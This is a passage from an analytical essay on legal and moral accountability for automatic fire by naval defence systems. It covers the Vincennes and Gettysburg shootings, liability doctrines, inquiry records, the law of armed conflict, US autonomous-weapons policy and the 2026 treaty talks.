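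Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander must train subordinates, step in to prevent violations, and discipline offenders. For software, they say, training would mean designing it to follow the law, testing it thoroughly and correcting its errors. They would extend liability beyond military commanders to developers, operators and the officials who buy the software. Their cases come from Israeli selection of land targets in Gaza. A source quoted by Bo said a person might spend 20 seconds on each target there.

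The proposal would give captains a strong reason to ask whether their IFF equipment works. However, it fits badly with how control is divided between captains and engineers. A captain decides where the ship sails and when automatic fire is on, and can switch the software off, but retraining it is an engineer's job. If courts treated both as commanders, they would need to limit each person's liability to what that person controlled. The title of an article by Alessandra Spadaro, which Bo cites, states the opposing view: "A Weapon is No Subordinate".

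Even when the law of war crimes does not cover a mistaken shooting, a navy can discipline an officer for negligence or dereliction of duty without proving that the officer wanted to harm civilians. Military discipline is therefore the more realistic sanction in most such cases, but it means the navy investigates and judges its own people.

### Claims against states and manufacturers

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The International Law Commission, a UN body, set out the rules in 2001 in articles that *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats as authoritative. Under these articles, whatever a navy's crew does in its official role counts as the state's act. So does a launch by a system the crew switched on, even if the software made the decision to launch.

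This is the strongest reply to the claim that nobody would answer for the deaths, but a state owes reparations only for an unlawful act. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, a later article with the same main title, points out that nobody is liable for harm that is lawful but unintended, however many civilians it affects. In both articles she proposes a new category of "war torts", which would make states pay for certain injuries without anyone having to prove a crime. Having to pay for mistaken shootings would also give states a financial reason to prevent them. Sparrow could still object that relatives who receive a payment from taxpayers don't learn which person's decision killed their family.

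Relatives who go to court themselves face further obstacles. Some families of those killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*. American law shields the government from claims over combat in time of war, and the court held that this covered the fighting in the Gulf although Congress had declared no war. It also dismissed the claims against the companies, reasoning that a manufacturer should not owe a duty of care that the navy did not owe in combat.

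Manufacturers have another defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to it but not to the government. This defence fits the helicopter escape hatch in *Boyle* better than a learned classifier, because a navy may specify the model's overall accuracy, but nobody specifies how it should label one particular airliner. The company would also have to show that it passed on what it knew, so it could lose the defence if it concealed a test result.

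Suing a foreign state elsewhere is no easier. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany over its forces' conduct in the Second World War. The International Court can hear disputes between states, but only if they have accepted its jurisdiction.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over Flight 655. The two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It expressed regret but described the payment as voluntary and admitted no liability. The families received money almost eight years after the shooting, and no court decided whether the United States had broken the law.

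### The moral crumple zone

Where the law is unclear, blame often falls on whoever was nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation at their expense.

Her leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the tank they used as a guide stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The operators did make the accident worse,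 but they were acting on wrong information from a badly designed control room.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Blame moved to the person in the seat, as Elish describes, but the driver was also partly at fault. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and she could have braked if she had been watching the road.

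For a warship, a fair test would be whether the person had the right information, enough time to use it, and the power to stop the shot. An officer who gets 2.4 seconds to approve a wrongly labelled track doesn't have enough time, and often lacks the right information as well. Naming this officer as the human in control of the weapon creates a crumple zone in advance. The coordinator on *Vincennes* who reported a descent had the correct altitude on his own display, so he had better information than Elish's operators did. Stress and a badly designed console may still excuse much of his error.

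*Gettysburg*'s captain was partly responsible. He had the authority to hold fire, and according to TWZ, investigators called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and said he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. But nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the IFF fault affected other ships too, so much of the responsibility lay with people he didn't command.

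The public can't tell whether those people faced any consequences, because the navy blacked out the names and punishments in its report. A senior officer told reporters that the navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" and that he felt no obligation to publish the results. U.S. Fleet Forces Command says only that the actions were appropriate. It says the captain of the carrier *Truman* was relieved after a collision because of a loss of confidence, but it gives no reason for the change of command on *Gettysburg*. The navy also uses "relieved" for routine handovers, so the change of command on *Gettysburg*, the best-known consequence, may not have been a punishment.

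After *Vincennes*, by contrast, the compensation was public, but the investigation led to no punishment, and in 1990 the navy gave the captain a medal for his service in command of the ship. Neither outcome gives relatives the named person and the reason that Sparrow says they are owed. The navy has grounds for protecting a 21-year-old sailor's name, but it could still publish the sanctions by role, for example "one watch officer, one maintenance supervisor, nobody in the software programme". That would show whether it had punished only the nearest operator.

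### Whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person

Some people would object to automatic fire even if someone were always held responsible for it. They argue that a machine can't appreciate what a human life is worth, so letting it decide to kill someone treats that person as an object. Sparrow develops a version of this objection in *Robots and respect* (2016), although he also thinks there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings. A reply with nearly the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed contrast with accepted weapons illusory. Artillery shells and naval mines are also incapable of respecting the people they kill.

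Defenders of the objection can answer that a person aimed the shell, which is a real difference but a smaller one than it seems. The captain of *Vincennes* weighed whether to kill the crew of an F-14 and never knowingly considered the 290 people he killed. He gave them no more recognition than a machine would have. The objection is therefore more convincing when the person firing knows who the target is.

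Requiring a human decision could also lead to more deaths. Suppose human crews would wrongly shoot down two airliners over a certain period and a machine would shoot down one. Anyone who still insisted on a human decision would have to explain why how the decision is made matters more than the lives of the other airliner's passengers. Some people would accept the extra deaths, and no experiment can show that they are wrong. But nobody has yet shown that a machine would do better, so navies don't face this choice today.

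How far the objection reaches at sea depends on the target:

- A missile has nobody aboard, so destroying it doesn't involve a decision to kill. The objection applies only to the risk that the "missile" is really an aircraft, or that debris hits someone.
- A crewed aircraft is the clearest case for it. If the ship selects the aircraft and fires, a machine has decided to kill the people inside, whether they are enemy pilots or passengers.
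- A small boat may carry attackers, fishermen or nobody at all, since navies and militias now use uncrewed boats packed with explosives. Software that can't tell these apart may be deciding to kill people without registering that they are there.

Boats also leave more time to decide than missiles do. At 40 knots, a boat needs about four minutes to cover 5 km, so a person can usually look at a camera image, send a warning and watch for raised hands. Limiting automatic fire to missiles, as suggested earlier, would therefore meet most of the objection. The difficult exception is a group of explosive boats that appears at close range from behind an island.

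### What an inquiry would need to know

Nobody can assign blame fairly without knowing what each person and program did. Aegis recorded a great deal of data aboard *Vincennes*, but not what the captain had selected on his console. An inquiry into an automatic engagement would need at least the following.

| Record | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| Raw radar detections and IFF replies, with the position each came from | Whether the evidence came from this aircraft |
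| Every change to a track's number, identity and threat score, and who or what made it | Where a wrong label began |
| What each screen showed and which track each person had selected | What the person who fired could have known |
| Active doctrine statements and firing modes, with times and names of approvers | Who allowed automatic fire, where and for how long |
| The exact software version, with its inputs and outputs | Whether the error happens again when they rerun it |
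| Voice circuits | Who spoke, who listened and who objected |
| Equipment faults, test results and the maker's warnings | Who knew of a fault before the shooting |

These records need a common clock. On *Vincennes*, about 20 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the captain turning the firing key. If the clocks on the voice recorder and the combat system had been half a minute apart, investigators could not have told whether the report came before the key was turned.

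A learned model needs extra care because the navy may replace it every few weeks, and nobody can rerun a decision if engineers have overwritten the version that made it. Saving the weights, the input data and the list of training data would let investigators replay the engagement and then change one thing at a time. They could restore the correct IFF reply, for example, and see whether the model still labels the aircraft hostile. This may reveal what caused the error even if nobody can explain the model's calculations.

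The crew and the manufacturer both have a reason to get rid of records that could be used against them, so a copy should go to an office that neither controls. An uncrewed boat should send its records ashore whenever it has a link, since it may sink with the only copy. An outside investigator with a security clearance could read the full records and publish the sequence of events, leaving out the ranges to protect secrets about the sensors.

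Civil aviation separates safety investigations from proceedings about blame so that witnesses will speak freely. Navies could protect interviews in the same way, but both kinds of inquiry should have access to the machine records. Otherwise, a sailor facing punishment might be unable to prove that the screen showed wrong information.

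## The law of armed conflict, national policy and treaty talks

An inquiry with all these records can work out what happened, but it needs rules to judge whether the shot was lawful. Some of these rules come from the law of armed conflict. Most of that law predates machine learning and never mentions automatic fire, so lawyers have to apply general duties to ships that can shoot by themselves. Governments have added their own policies, and diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing a treaty.

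### Which rules apply at sea

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, states the main duties in detail:

- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be protected.
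- Weapons review: before adopting a new weapon, determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The Protocol counts violence in defence as an attack, so a ship that fires at an approaching aircraft is attacking it in the legal sense. But its detailed rules on attacks apply to naval warfare only where civilians on land may be affected. For fighting at sea or in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions" and otherwise leaves the existing law of naval warfare in place. The duty to review weapons is not limited to cases where civilians on land may be affected. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

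A ship firing at an aircraft over open water is mostly subject to customary law, which states have built up through practice. Two groups of experts have written that law down, one in the *San Remo Manual* of 1994 and the other in the *Newport Manual* of 2023, which the US Naval War College published. Neither manual is binding. The *Newport Manual* treats naval warfare as a field with its own rules.

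All of this assumes an armed conflict. *Stark*'s crew was not at war with Iraq, and a ship in that position relies on the right of self-defence, which allows only necessary and proportionate force. Since 1998, an amendment to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation has also barred states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, without changing their rights under the UN Charter.

The law of armed conflict doesn't protect a navy's own aircraft from the navy's mistakes. The *Gettysburg* shooting and the Patriot shootings in Iraq hit friendly forces, so only national rules and military discipline applied.

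### A missile, an airliner and a fishing boat

The law is easy to apply to an incoming anti-ship missile, which is a military objective with nobody aboard. If the missile has been correctly identified, shooting at it satisfies the rule of distinction, whether a person or a doctrine statement triggers the weapon. Proportionality matters only if debris or stray rounds might hit someone, such as the crew of a nearby merchant ship.

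The *San Remo Manual* exempts civil airliners from attack while they are innocently employed in their normal role. If an airliner breaks that condition, a warship's crew may attack it only if they cannot divert it for inspection or control it in any other way, the breach is grave enough to make the aircraft a military objective, and the expected civilian harm is not disproportionate. If there is doubt about whether an exempt aircraft is helping the enemy's military action, it is presumed not to be.

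This presumption would have done little to protect Flight 655. It covers an aircraft that the crew knows is an airliner but suspects of helping the enemy, and the crew of *Vincennes* didn't know that Flight 655 was an airliner. For an unidentified contact, the relevant rule is the one on precautions, which requires the crew to take all feasible measures to gather information and to limit the attack to military objectives. The manual sets no level of certainty, so it can't settle whether a 70 per cent chance that a contact is hostile is enough to justify an attack. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

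Which precautions are feasible depends largely on how much time the crew has. A fast missile leaves almost none, so the crew has to take most precautions earlier, when it writes the doctrine statement and sets its limits. The *San Remo Manual* calls on warring states, neutral states and air traffic authorities to keep warships continuously informed of civil routes, flight plans and identification codes. A captain who allowed automatic fire at aircraft without asking for that information could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

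Small coastal fishing boats are also exempt from attack if they stick to their normal work, submit to identification and inspection, and obey orders to stop or move away. These conditions depend on someone aboard the warship being able to give an order and see whether the boat obeys. An automatic gun can't do that unless its designers add a warning and a way to recognise the response. Most boats approach slowly enough for a person to do this, so automatic fire is much harder to justify legally against boats than against missiles.

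### Estimating civilian harm in advance

Even a careful proportionality judgement would not reveal that the crew has misidentified the target. A captain who believes that a contact is a fighter over empty sea expects no civilian deaths and so has nothing to weigh against the military advantage.

The officer who activates a doctrine statement is in a better position to count the possible victims. In the earlier example, one airliner in 10,000 fitted the statement and 50 passed each day. If each carries 150 people and every shot is fatal, the expected number of civilian deaths is

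- two hours: 4 airliners × 0.0001 × 150 = 0.06
- thirty days: 1,500 airliners × 0.0001 × 150 = 22.5

The first figure would be hard to call excessive if the crew expects a missile attack in those two hours. The second figure would be very hard to defend on a routine patrol.

It is unsettled whether the law requires this calculation, because that depends on when the attack begins. If it begins when the interceptor launches, nobody judges proportionality at that moment, although the rule was written for human judgement. If it begins when the captain activates the statement, the captain can apply the rule, but a statement might stay active for weeks without any enemy appearing, and that is hard to call an attack. Under either reading, the general duty to take reasonable precautions would still cover the captain's choice, so the captain should not be able to ignore the 22.5.

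### Reviewing a weapon that changes

States carry out their own weapons reviews and don't have to publish them. A review of a new bullet can reach one conclusion that covers nearly all uses, but automatic fire at aircraft might be lawful in mid-ocean and unlawful under an airway. A useful review would therefore state where, and against which targets, crews may use each mode.

Machine learning makes legal review harder because a retrained model may behave differently from the one the lawyers reviewed. The US Department of Defense requires a legal review when it buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, but its directive does not define how large a change counts as a modification. If every retraining counts, lawyers may need to review a ship's software every few weeks.

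The Pentagon is also shortening some reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum of 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Ten days may be enough to read a test report but not to run 3,000 new trials on climbing airliners, so the limit is reasonable only if the "required information" includes the results of those trials.

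### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, which sets the American rules on autonomous weapons, is more specific than the law of armed conflict. It also covers friendly aircraft, because it aims to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

Developers must test the weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must show that it completes engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that if it can't, it stops or asks an operator for further input. After a software change, they must test whether important safety features still work. The controls must give operators clear feedback on the state of the system. The crew of *Gettysburg*, whose Aegis system is much older than the directive, lacked this feedback and didn't know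 that their IFF equipment was faulty.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon's design and the plans for using it account for risks to non-targets. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

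Most automatic ship defences don't need senior approval. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" in local defence of a crewed platform against time-critical or saturation attacks. The testing and legal duties still apply, and officials must document why the weapon qualifies. Commanders need specific approval to use it for any other purpose. For example, they would need approval to use a gun exempted for stopping missiles to patrol automatically for suspicious boats.

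The exemption may cover more than missiles. The directive takes its definition of "materiel" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which has traditionally counted ships and aircraft as materiel. On that reading, a crewed fighter is a materiel target even though destroying it would probably kill the pilot. The exemption doesn't cover weapons that target people as such, but it doesn't distinguish between crewed and uncrewed targets.

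In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption from senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, it isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks, so, read literally, it applies in more situations. There is a practical reason to make uncrewed vessels easier to defend, since nobody aboard can drive off a boarding party. But the case for automatic fire is weaker when there is no crew to save, so the exemption needs at least the same limit as the one for crewed ships.

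The exemption still requires operator supervision, so a boat that kept firing by itself after losing its radio link would be hard to fit within it.

Even people inside the Pentagon have misread these rules. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise the engagement, and calls him "simply wrong". Outsiders can learn little about how the Pentagon applies the directive. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still largely unforthcoming.

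### The revision due in September 2026

These rules may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text seems to have become public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes the Pentagon's plans for a new drone headquarters but does not mention a revised directive. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine that spring. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text remains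 the only public guide to American policy.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision might contain. It orders faster adoption of AI and requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition sets no time limit, so a gun that its crew can switch off only after it has hit the wrong aircraft might arguably count as controllable. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but the obligations in the paragraph that does so concern free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, not mistaken shootings.

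Congress may add its own rules. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that drafts of the 2027 defence bill include provisions on autonomous weapons policy.

### The targeting doctrine and the Pentagon's assurance

The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further than the directive in describing where the military is heading. It calls current practice "human in the loop" but expects AI to start actions while people monitor it. According to NDTV, its new chapter on the future says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

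The Pentagon official who promised a human "always in the loop" also said that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. The statement is harder to reconcile with Phalanx in automatic mode. It can be true only if "AI" excludes systems that follow written rules. That is a defensible use of the word, but it doesn't make the people on a misidentified aircraft any safer.

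The doctrine mainly governs how forces plan and choose their attacks, while a captain defending a ship acts under rules of engagement. It will probably affect a combat information centre indirectly, through the software the navy buys and the habits officers learn. In November 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave a broader assurance in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*: "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period." The directive also uses the word "appropriate" without defining it, so his statement doesn't establish whether anyone must approve a shot.

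### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to set limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude model ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion. The department labelled Anthropic a national security threat, and Michael still called it a risk in November. By then the Pentagon was using models from other companies.

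NDTV reports that Anthropic thought the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry, because a military can't depend on a tool that its supplier might withdraw during a war. The June memorandum requires contracts or other measures to prevent any company from disabling or blocking an AI system that American forces rely on.

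These positions differ less on reliability than on who decides. A supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than its customer does, but voters can't remove a company's managers, and a private contract is a poor substitute for a public rule. "Any lawful use" is also a loose limit as long as the law sets no minimum accuracy for telling an airliner from a missile.

### Other governments and the Red Cross

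*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British defence ministry's 2022 policy, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand, so Britain does not require a person to approve every shot. A doctrine statement could count as human involvement if its limits suit the traffic around the ship.

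The Netherlands has relied on a narrower definition of an autonomous weapon, which two Dutch advisory councils proposed in 2015. Under this definition, a human decides to deploy the weapon, which then selects and engages targets that match preset criteria, and no human can stop the attack once it has begun. The Dutch-designed Goalkeeper, a close-in gun like Phalanx, falls outside the definition if a sailor can switch it off in time. The Goalkeeper may fall within it when firing a two-second burst, because a sailor may not have time to stop the gun.

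China's definition is narrower still. Its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks described weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any navy would want a weapon with all five features. A ban on such weapons would not cover Aegis, Phalanx or most systems a navy might realistically build. China later proposed separating acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones and prohibiting only the latter.

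Russia has argued in its papers for the talks that existing law is sufficient and has opposed a binding treaty. It has described the weapons under discussion as uncrewed equipment, other than munitions, that works with no operator involvement. This description excludes a gun on a crewed warship.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, takes a stricter view. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and use where civilians are present. It also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in time.

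### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The ICRC counted 163 states that supported the call, according to A News. Such a resolution shows what governments favor but doesn't bind them.

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had already agreed on elements for an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Before the review conference of 16 to 20 November, Human Rights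 Watch urged states in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) to base a protocol on those elements and negotiate it within a year. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker result. The experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

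Both reactions are fair, because states that had discussed the subject for a decade have agreed to write something, but any of them can still insist that it be voluntary. A navy buying a combat system in 2027 will do so without knowing the outcome.

### How a treaty would treat existing ship defences

Phalanx in automatic mode fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but the talks concern *lethal* autonomous weapons, and a government could argue that a gun that fires only at missiles isn't one. The table applies each published position to two settings on a crewed warship. The classifications are inferences, not government rulings.

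| Position | Close-in gun that fires only at missiles | Doctrine statement that fires at aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Exempt from senior review against time-critical or saturation attacks | Also exempt against such attacks, if a crewed aircraft counts as materiel |
| Britain, 2022 | Acceptable if the crew has set suitable limits | Acceptable only if the limits suit local air traffic |
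| Netherlands, 2015 | Autonomous only if nobody can stop the attack | Same test, and harder to pass once an interceptor has left |
| China, 2018 | Outside the definition | Outside, unless it has all five features |
| Russia | Outside, because the ship has a crew | Outside, for the same reason |
| ICRC, 2021 | Probably allowed, within limits | Very hard to allow where airliners fly |

Almost every position would allow the close-in gun, so a treaty need not leave ships defenceless. The main risk to the gun is a loosely worded requirement that a person be able to intervene in time. If this meant being able to stop every shot, it would outlaw the gun against the fastest missiles, where its use is easiest to justify. The gun would comply if a supervisor only had to be able to switch it off between engagements. Drafters could also write an explicit exception for defence against incoming munitions.

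The main dispute is over automatic fire at aircraft. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people might not apply, because the ship selects the aircraft and not the pilot, but its proposed limits on targets and places would. Those limits would hardly hinder a navy operating near an airway in peacetime. In a major war, the same navy might face dozens of crewed bombers over an ocean that airlines had stopped crossing, and would then have a much better case for automatic fire.

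A treaty that allowed automatic fire at missiles but not at aircraft would be difficult to check. An inspector can count a ship's launchers, but the same launcher can be used against both, and the crew can change the doctrine statement in minutes. Other governments would have to rely on the ship's own logs, which navies have good military reasons to keep secret. Governments could at least agree to keep these logs and to give them to an independent inquiry if a ship shot down a civilian aircraft.
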